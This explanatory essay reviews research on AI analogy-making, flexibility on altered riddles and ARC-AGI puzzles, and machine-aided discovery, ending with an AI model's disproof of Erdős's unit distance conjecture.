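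GPT-3 first suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After reading the story about the general, it proposed the converging rays. When Webb and colleagues added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 went back to the injection, and it proposed the rays only when they told it to consider the stories. On this informal test, GPT-3 behaved much like people, who can use an analogy when someone points it out but often fail to notice it themselves.

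### A change of alphabet

The ordinary alphabet and published letter puzzles appear constantly in training text, so Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested people and GPT-3 on puzzles with a rearranged alphabet, and on some in which letters moved two places instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in an early version of their own study.

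Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles also tested counting. The puzzles used an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. In one example, b f z t becomes b f z n, and the task is to change p d i c in the same way. One way to solve this is to number the letters by their position in the alphabet. The first change is then from 6, 7, 8, 9 to 6, 7, 8, 10, so 21, 22, 23, 24 becomes 21, 22, 23, 25, or p d i s. Language models of the time were poor at counting items in a list, so they might have understood the analogy but miscounted the letters.

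To test this explanation, the researchers let GPT-4 write and run its own code. It solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as the 196 human participants, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. When it could use code, GPT-4 usually wrote some to number the letters, though nobody had told it to. On one type of problem it got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to find how far apart the letters were.

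This supports the idea that something other than analogy was holding GPT-4 back, but it doesn't show that the obstacle was counting. Webb and colleagues had told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning and generally did. GPT-4 might therefore have improved partly because it could work through the problem in steps.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. They argued that nobody needs to know that c is the 24th letter to see that s follows it. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the original puzzles.

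Their new study compared 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on puzzles that used different alphabets. Some alphabets had 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, most with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of these puzzles, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. The gap was smaller on the hardest puzzles because everyone did badly, with people solving 26 per cent and GPT-4 20 per cent.

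Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models directly which letter came before or after another in the new alphabets. GPT-4 was right at least 97 per cent of the time, so it could evidently find a letter's neighbour. The puzzle takes more steps, because a model must work out the change, find the matching letter and then look up its neighbour, and GPT-4 had to do this without writing out any of the steps. Models often fail to combine separately learned facts in this way, even when they can recall each one, so the two sides may have been describing the same weakness.

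In the original grids of digits, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people scored 72 per cent on the original grids and 77 per cent on the new ones. Counting doesn't explain this drop. GPT-4 may have found the original grids easier because the answer came at the end of the text, where a model trained to predict the next word would normally supply it.

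On story analogies, GPT-4 also chose the right story more often when it came first (18 times out of 18) than when it came second (13 out of 18). The order did not affect people's performance. With only 18 stories, the size of this effect is uncertain, but a preference for the first story has nothing to do with analogy and would distort any score.

### Children and secret codes

To find out whether children could do what the models could not, Stevenson and colleagues gave simple letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. All three groups started with the ordinary alphabet, then did equivalent puzzles with Greek letters and with a list of symbols, which the researchers described to the children as secret codes. The symbol list began * @ %, so a change from * @ to * % meant replacing the last symbol with the next one in the list.

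| Group | Ordinary alphabet | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models did about as well as the children or better with the ordinary alphabet but worse than the children with symbols, even though the models were given the list and had just solved puzzles with the same rules.

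The models could still repeat a symbol easily, but they did poorly when they had to move back one place or forward two. Depending on the model, 5 to 21 per cent of answers copied a change literally, as in xyd, compared with almost none of the people's answers. Claude could name a symbol's neighbours when asked directly, so missing information about the order doesn't explain all its mistakes.

Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, which left almost no room to write out steps. Neither they nor Lewis and Mitchell tested reasoning models, and every model in these studies dates from 2024 or earlier. The results are strong evidence that a good score with the ordinary alphabet did not prove a general ability to draw analogies, but weak evidence about current models, which can work through a puzzle before answering. Researchers have tested many newer models on ARC puzzles, which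 also require working out a rule from a few examples.

### Where the relation gets lost

A wrong answer could mean that a model failed to find the relation, or that it found the relation but failed to use it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked inside three fairly small open models to find out which. They used analogies like the one about Austen and Orwell, but only where the model knew both facts. They also removed any that the model could solve without seeing the complete first pair, so that it could not get the answer from "*1984*" alone.

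The researchers first blocked attention from the end of the sentence to each earlier part. In the middle and upper layers, blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" hurt the model's performance a lot, while blocking "*Persuasion*" hurt it very little. By those layers, the model's internal state at "Jane Austen" seems to contain what the model needs from the first pair.

They then put these internal states into another prompt that encouraged the model to describe them. When a model had solved an analogy, the description often included the relation, such as "author of". When it had failed, the relation was much more likely to be missing, although the state still contained facts about the person or thing. In these failures, the models had often recognised Jane Austen, for example, without representing her connection to the book.

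Lee and colleagues tried to repair these failures by replacing the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved. For example, they might replace *Persuasion* and Austen with another book and its author. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the errors, depending on the model.

The researchers then copied the internal state from the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which joins the two halves of the sentence. This corrected 26 to 38 per cent of the remaining errors. Some of the models had apparently represented the relation but not passed it on to the point in the sentence where it had to be applied. People, by contrast, tend to find it hard to discover a relation but fairly easy to apply it, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite.

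The problem is probably somewhat harder to fix than these repairs suggest. The researchers tried copying between many combinations of layers and reported the best one, and they tested only three relations: books and authors, musical works and composers, and places and official languages. Even with both repairs, 38 to 50 per cent of the errors remained.

In a separate test, the models had to choose between a story with the same underlying pattern as the original and one that only shared many of its nouns. When they chose correctly, their internal states matched up corresponding parts of the two analogous stories, such as "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When they chose wrongly, their internal states usually matched the original better with the story that shared its nouns. This matching resembles what psychologists think people do when they compare two situations, but the correlation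 doesn't show that it produced the right answers.

### Borrowing from distant things

Inventors sometimes find an analogy by accident. In 1941, George de Mestral found burrs stuck to his dog after a walk, saw their tiny hooks under a microscope and went on to invent Velcro. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, tested whether people and language models would have more original ideas if they were given something from another domain to draw an analogy from.

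In one study, 140 people and seven models invented features for ten products, including a car, a backpack and a desk. Some had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus, a pickle or an orchestra. Others had to think of a user need and design a feature to meet it. About 1,000 people then rated the ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them.

Borrowing from a random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. The models' ideas were more original than people's under both sets of instructions, but borrowing from a random source did not make them more original overall. Sources more distant in meaning from the product led to more original ideas for both people and models. For example, an octopus inspired a car that could cling to steep walls, while a sofa inspired softer trainers.

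OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most original ideas. Borrowing helped them only when the source was distant enough. The gain was 0.12 points for the more distant half of the pairings and 0.24 for the most distant tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that models already produce fairly distant ideas without help, so a nearby source adds nothing. But that doesn't explain why the best models gained more from distant sources than the others did. They may be better at using such sources.

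People also more often copied how the source looked or felt, while models more often copied how it worked. Given a pickle, many people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. Given a cactus, people suggested a backpack with thorns to deter thieves, and a model suggested one that collected water from the air. The most original tenth of people's borrowed ideas included a green desk that smelled of vinegar and released juice when squeezed. These ideas were about as original as the models' best, but 0.81 points less useful.

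With the invented alphabets, the models copied literally, while people carried the relation over. The difference may depend on how much of the material was covered in training. A pickle and a car make an unusual pair, but training text includes plenty about how each of them works. It doesn't include the order of an invented list of symbols, so a model has to work out the relations on the spot. Success with unusual pairs of familiar things therefore doesn't guarantee success with unfamiliar things.

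One of the researchers scored all 1,400 borrowed ideas for how far they relied on appearance or function, which weakens the comparison between people and models. People may also have put in less effort. To explore this, the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person who doesn't think much. Their answers became shorter but still mostly concerned how things worked. When told to answer like an artist who notices how things look and feel, the models proposed pickle-green cars too.

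## Can machines change approach when a problem is deceptive or new?

Some problems look familiar but need a different approach from the one they suggest, unlike puzzles with invented alphabets, which look strange but follow ordinary rules. In Luchins's water jar experiments, after only a few practice problems, people kept using the method they had learned even when a different one was needed. Language models are trained on a huge number of problems with solutions, which gives them far more opportunity to form such habits.

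### Riddles with the trick removed

A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. How is this possible? The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the ending so that the cowboy rode out on Monday. This version has no puzzle to solve, but it still sounds like a riddle.

The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and made a second version of each without the trick, changing as few words as they could. They asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, requesting one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave each of 100 people at Princeton University three riddles and three altered versions.

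| | Genuine riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

Models and people did about equally well across both kinds of question, at 68 and 66 per cent, but they made opposite mistakes. People often took genuine riddles too literally. The models looked for a trick in half of the altered versions, which accounted for 91 per cent of their errors on them. For example, one altered question asks how a horse tied to a post by a five-metre rope reached food three metres away. In the original, the food is fifteen metres away, and the answer is that the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. That answer contradicts the altered version, which says the rope is tied to a post.

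People also adjusted their approach more than the models did. People tried a non-literal answer on 63 per cent of genuine riddles and 12 per cent of altered ones, while the models tried one on 83 and 50 per cent.

To find out how much the models relied on memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A familiar win similarly kept Bilalić's chess players from seeing a shorter one. But Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude and still solved most of the altered versions, so a model can remember a riddle without repeating the old answer.

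No model used extended reasoning in this study, and a one-sentence explanation leaves little room to notice a mistake and start again. The results therefore reflect a model's first reaction more than what it can do when it has time to check. The human participants had no time limit. They also saw both kinds of question in one session, so they may have realized that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each question on its own.

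Some of the altered questions are also doubtful. One original has a sentence about a railroad crossing, then asks whether you can spell "that" without any Rs, where "that" seems to refer to the sentence. The altered version asks about Ts instead, and the expected answer is no, because "that" contains a T. It still depends on the trick of treating "that" as the word to spell. However, the researchers accepted unexpected answers if they made sense, including one about a horse called Sunday that left on a Monday, and a stricter marking scheme gave the same overall pattern.

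### When the rule changes

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task tests flexibility more directly, because the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning. Hao, Alexandre and Yu gave the task to models that can process images (*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, 2025). The models matched or exceeded human performance when they received the cards as text and reasoned step by step, but their results depended heavily on both conditions. This suggests that written reasoning helps a model abandon a rule that has stopped working. However, psychologists have used the task since the 1940s, and a model trained on their writing may have learned that the rule would change. A fairer test of flexibility would use rules that no one has described to the model.

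### Puzzles that nobody has practised

In 2019 the software engineer François Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. He thought most tests of AI measured skill at particular tasks, and designers can produce such skill by giving a program enough practice or building in their own knowledge. A program that has played millions of games of Go may play superbly, but its skill is poor evidence of how quickly it would learn another game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it needs.

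Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle of this type, the first grid has a yellow rectangular outline, with red squares scattered inside and outside it. In the second grid, the red squares inside the rectangle have turned green. The solver then gets a new grid, perhaps with a larger rectangle in another position, and must produce the exact output. The puzzle requires only basic ideas such as "object" and "inside", but the solver has to work out which ones matter.

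The first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for five years. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. That December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on 100 hidden puzzles, at about $27 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, it reached 87.5 per cent.

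ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that often combine several rules. Its designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a released version of o3 scored 53 per cent on the first set but only 3 per cent on the second, and treats scores below 5 per cent as probably noise. A month later, Claude Opus 4 had the highest score of the models in ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model Is Best*, at 8.6 per cent. The best entry in that year's public competition reached 24 per cent. By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both sets as "effectively saturated", largely because of software that developers built around the models.

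The fall from 53 to 3 per cent shows that machines could succeed on the first set without a general ability to handle new puzzles. But they caught up on the second set in about a year, so it was not a lasting limit.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed grids with simple two-dimensional games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. The player has to try things, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. If something unexpected happens, the theory may be wrong and the plan may need to change. This is much closer to the flexibility people need in ordinary life, because the player learns about the problem only by acting.

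The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline:

score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person completes a level in 10 actions and a machine takes 100. The machine scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1 per cent. A machine that took twice as many actions as the person would score 25 per cent, so a low score can mean that the machine solved a game slowly, not that it failed.

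The best model at the launch scored 0.50 per cent, according to the paper's revised figures. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the company's next main model scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent under conditions that used OpenAI's own features.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. The harness also removed the oldest moves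 when the record grew too long. OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning and summarised long records, which raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the official score was too low, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect in its own tests of Astra. ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

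| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, the effort setting hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with the setting at "none" in OpenAI's harness, which kept that reasoning, than at the maximum in the standard one. The most likely explanation is that Astra could build on what it had already worked out instead of reconstructing it before every move. Lampinen's arrangement, which put a relevant earlier experience back in the context window, had a similar advantage.

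The suitable figure depends on the question. The standard harness lets researchers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, so 62.7 per cent is the right figure to set beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. For a comparison with people, there is a good case for the higher figure, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general features of this kind if a company offers them to all its users and did not develop them for ARC, but he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark.

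### Did Astra play as efficiently as people?

With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. It tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not chosen for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

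People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it kept track of what it had learned. It invented a shorthand for objects, positions and unfinished plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number attached to each verb identifies part of a mechanism by its colour, and the entry lists the changes in the order to make them.

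ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game, it began with a program that found routes. It then added rules for fighting guards, modelled the patrols that moved through the maze, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra clearly revised its approach as the problem turned out to be different from what it first seemed. People in the trials had no such tools, so the example doesn't show that Astra would do better than a person with the same tools.

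### The right answer for the wrong reason

A correct answer doesn't prove that a solver has found the intended rule. In the puzzle with the yellow rectangle, suppose the red squares inside it are always the ones nearest the middle of the grid. A solver could turn the red squares nearest the middle green and get every example right, then fail when the rectangle appears in a corner.

In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Melanie Mitchell and a colleague designed ConceptARC to expose such shortcuts. Its 480 test grids, all intended to be easy for people, cover sixteen ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with many different puzzles for each. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) explains that a solver who understands "inside" should cope with all the variations, while one who relies on an accidental feature of a particular puzzle should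 not. People did well on every idea, and the programs of the time did much worse.

Newer models can match people's accuracy, so Mitchell's group looked for another way to tell understanding from a shortcut. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), they asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, and compared the answers with rules people had written. When the grids were given as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules more often relied on superficial features. When the grids were given as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the models' understanding with text and understated it with images. Stated rules are imperfect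 evidence too, because people and models don't always describe accurately how they reached an answer.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator that makes new puzzles for the same sixteen ideas. They used it to produce 1,600 puzzles, each with ten test grids. A solver who has worked out a puzzle's rule should get all ten right, apart from slips. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24 per cent of the puzzles.

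The best model would get all ten grids right about 1 per cent of the time if it had an independent 63.5 per cent chance on each (0.635 to the tenth power), and about 63 per cent of the time if it either knew a rule perfectly or missed it completely. The results lie between these extremes, so models probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles, and for others used one that worked only on certain grids or made mistakes in applying a good one.

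Scores also varied with the type of puzzle. Qwen scored 83 per cent when the rule involved the centre of something, but 36 per cent for "same and different" and 33 per cent for counting. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models, which anyone can download, and all were far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so their results don't show how Astra would do.

They also looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their details and rules were quite different. Puzzles based on the same idea, such as "inside", grouped together less clearly. The models had evidently formed some general categories, though not the ones the designers intended. This counts against the view that the models merely memorise each kind of puzzle. People may well group the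 puzzles by operation too.

### How much practice and how much money?

Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, so a high score is weaker evidence of intelligence if it took a great deal of practice. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes in a game, but not what the player did beforehand. A language model's training includes far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, though people also arrive with years of experience of objects, obstacles and games. Astra's result shows that it can learn a new game in fewer moves than most people, but not that it needed less experience overall to gain that ability.

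Developers can also train directly for a test. The version of o3 that scored 75.7 per cent had trained on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, as ARC Prize disclosed at the time. Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising their answers but not from practising on similar puzzles, and a generator like Mondorf and colleagues' could supply thousands. But such practice is not enough by itself. Two models that the researchers trained from scratch on generated puzzles averaged only 18 and 7 per cent, well below the best general-purpose models.

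A solver can also do fairly well without resembling either a person or a language model. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short sets of instructions that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. They report that it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, while Claude Opus 4 had scored 8.6 per cent on hidden puzzles the year before at $1.93 each. The comparison is rough because the puzzles were different. Case and Danger also built ways of recognising basic patterns into AlexNot, much as the programmers of the old logic program had separated essential operations from inessential ones.

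Large models remain expensive to run. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts. Costs could fall quickly. The winning competition entry in 2025 cost 20 cents a puzzle, ARC Prize reported, and scored nearly three times as high as Claude Opus 4. Astra's best run in OpenAI's harness also cost less than its best run in the standard one, because the model repeated less of its earlier reasoning.

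ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major advance but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Players who form the right theory can therefore rely on it and will know when they have won, whereas a scientist may spend years on a question without knowing whether it is the right one to ask.

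## Have machines made discoveries by connecting distant ideas?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked more than one guest why language models, which have memorised almost everything people have written down, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. His question prompted Gwern's proposal for a daydreaming model, and he was still asking it in April 2025. Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, the economist Tyler Cowen recalled quipping in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but he had since become less sure of this.

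His medical example was a reasonable one, because someone had already made a discovery of this kind just by reading.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, proposed that fish oil might help. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains that he compared the titles of articles on the two subjects by hand. Articles about Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Articles about fish oil reported that it thins the blood and makes platelets clump less, but nobody had connected these findings.

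Swanson's method works wherever one group of researchers has linked A to B, another has linked B to C, and neither reads the other's work. He called the unnoticed link between A and C "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he also used the method to link magnesium with migraine.

A link like this is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil and then put their hands in cold water. Among patients with no underlying disease, cold no longer set off an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his method in *Verification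 of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The trial does support his method, but only modestly because the groups were so small.

A computer can easily find pairs of links that share a middle term, but it finds far too many. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program ranked the list by the number of shared links, and 1,512th when it used a more sophisticated statistical measure. On the lists for migraine, magnesium came 166th and 458th by the same two measures. Swanson hadn't picked fish oil out of a list like this, so the program faced a harder task than he did. Some of the items above fish oil may have deserved a trial too, but a doctor could not have tested a thousand of them.

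### Ten solutions that already existed

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them on a website. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved. The problems have become an informal test of how well AI does mathematics. Epoch has built a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to make the test more rigorous.

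In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, in a post he later deleted. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

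GPT-5's searches were still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how researchers gave it a link to each problem, or a screenshot, and told it to search for a solution. A mathematician looking for an existing solution usually has to follow long chains of references or guess the phrase its author used, whereas GPT-5 could often work from a vague description. Recognising a problem in someone else's vocabulary takes association of a sort, but the searches don't answer Patel because the mathematics already existed.

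By January 2026 models were producing their own proofs, mostly for problems that had attracted little effort. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls these problems low-hanging fruit. One turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Some people concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial, and in April Bloom replied with a list of ten important ones. An OpenAI model solved one of them a month later.

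### Points one unit apart

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface.

A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points.

In 1946 Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. In a grid with a spacing of 1, each point has twelve others at a distance of 5. Four lie straight along its row or column, and eight lie three steps in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, all twelve are one unit away. Some other distances give each point even more neighbours, provided the grid is large enough that its edges don't matter much.

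| Distance that becomes one unit | Points at that distance | Unit pairs among n points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | about 2n |
| 5 steps | 12 | about 6n |
| 25 steps | 20 | about 10n |
| 65 steps | 36 | about 18n |

Longer distances need larger grids, so the gain comes slowly. With the best choice of distance, a grid of n points has about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the exponent can't stay above 4/3, and nobody has substantially improved on that since.

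On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model had found arrangements, with as many points as you like, whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the exponent can be 1.014. The difference is too small to notice on paper, since n^0.014 doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture was about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so even this small excess disproves it.

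### From grids to number fields

To see where the new arrangement comes from, let the grid point a steps across and b steps up stand for the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number 5 is no longer prime among the Gaussian integers, because (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit.

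Every prime that splits like this gives a choice of two factors, and combining the choices for several primes produces many different unit steps. This is why 65, which is 5 × 13, does so well in the table. Erdős in effect got more steps by using more and more primes.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system in which they are factored. Algebraic number theory studies such systems, called number fields, which contain the roots of particular equations, just as the Gaussian integers contain the square root of −1. The degree of a field measures how complicated it is. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one ordinary prime can split into f pairs of factors, giving f choices instead of one. The number of unit steps can then grow exponentially with f.

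A number in such a field corresponds to f points in the plane, one for each way of interpreting the roots. The construction collects the numbers whose f points all lie within a fixed distance of the centre, then draws only one of the f points for each number. In the fields the model used, a step that has length 1 under one interpretation has length 1 under all of them. A number whose points all lie well within the fixed distance therefore stays in the collection after any of these steps.

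The numbers of points and unit pairs now both grow exponentially with f. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there are 100^f points and 110^f unit pairs. The number of pairs is then the number of points raised to the power log 110 ÷ log 100, or about 1.02, and this exponent now stays constant as f grows instead of falling.

Keeping the second figure above the first is hard. As the degree rises, a field's whole numbers usually become sparser and factorisation into primes fails in more ways, and either problem could cancel the gain. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which both problems stay limited. Number theorists already knew how to build one, using a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s, but had never had a reason to apply it to points in a plane.

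### What a human solver would have needed

Nine mathematicians checked the proof, shortened it and added their own comments. Bloom was one of them. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, he lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the counterexample:

1. Spend a significant amount of time on the problem.
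2. Seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős often said he believed it.
3. Think it worth a long effort to extend the old grid construction to other number fields.
4. Know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results would finish the job.

None of these is very unusual, but few people would meet all four. If each held for one mathematician in ten, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would qualify.

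The second condition looks a lot like the fixation that Luchins produced with his water jars. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, says he had thought a little about the problem but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically through the details of the crucial one. Here people clung to the familiar answer, whereas on the altered riddles models did so more than people. Shankar allows that the model may simply be biased towards attempting constructions, in which case it was lucky that this problem called for one.

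Sawin explains why even someone who met the third condition might have given up. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose one new field and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives the same bound Erdős had, whichever field you choose, so nothing suggests that the field matters. The bound improves only if you keep the region fixed and let the degree of the field grow.

Jacob Tsimerman had come close when he briefly looked for a counterexample using a series of fields, but he kept their degree limited. He did think of increasing the degree, which he calls "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and it takes a lot of time to pursue. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed.

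The path runs from the grid to the Gaussian integers, then to other number fields, then to fields of growing degree, and finally to the work of Golod and Shafarevich. Like the path from the civil war to the Roman penny, it consists of fairly short steps and looks like a leap only when the steps in between are left out.

### New technique or old tools?

Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier work by number theorists, and Bloom notes that the proof introduces no powerful new tools for geometry. A columnist for the Mathematical Association of America says the model succeeded because it pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known methods until one worked. The columnist adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

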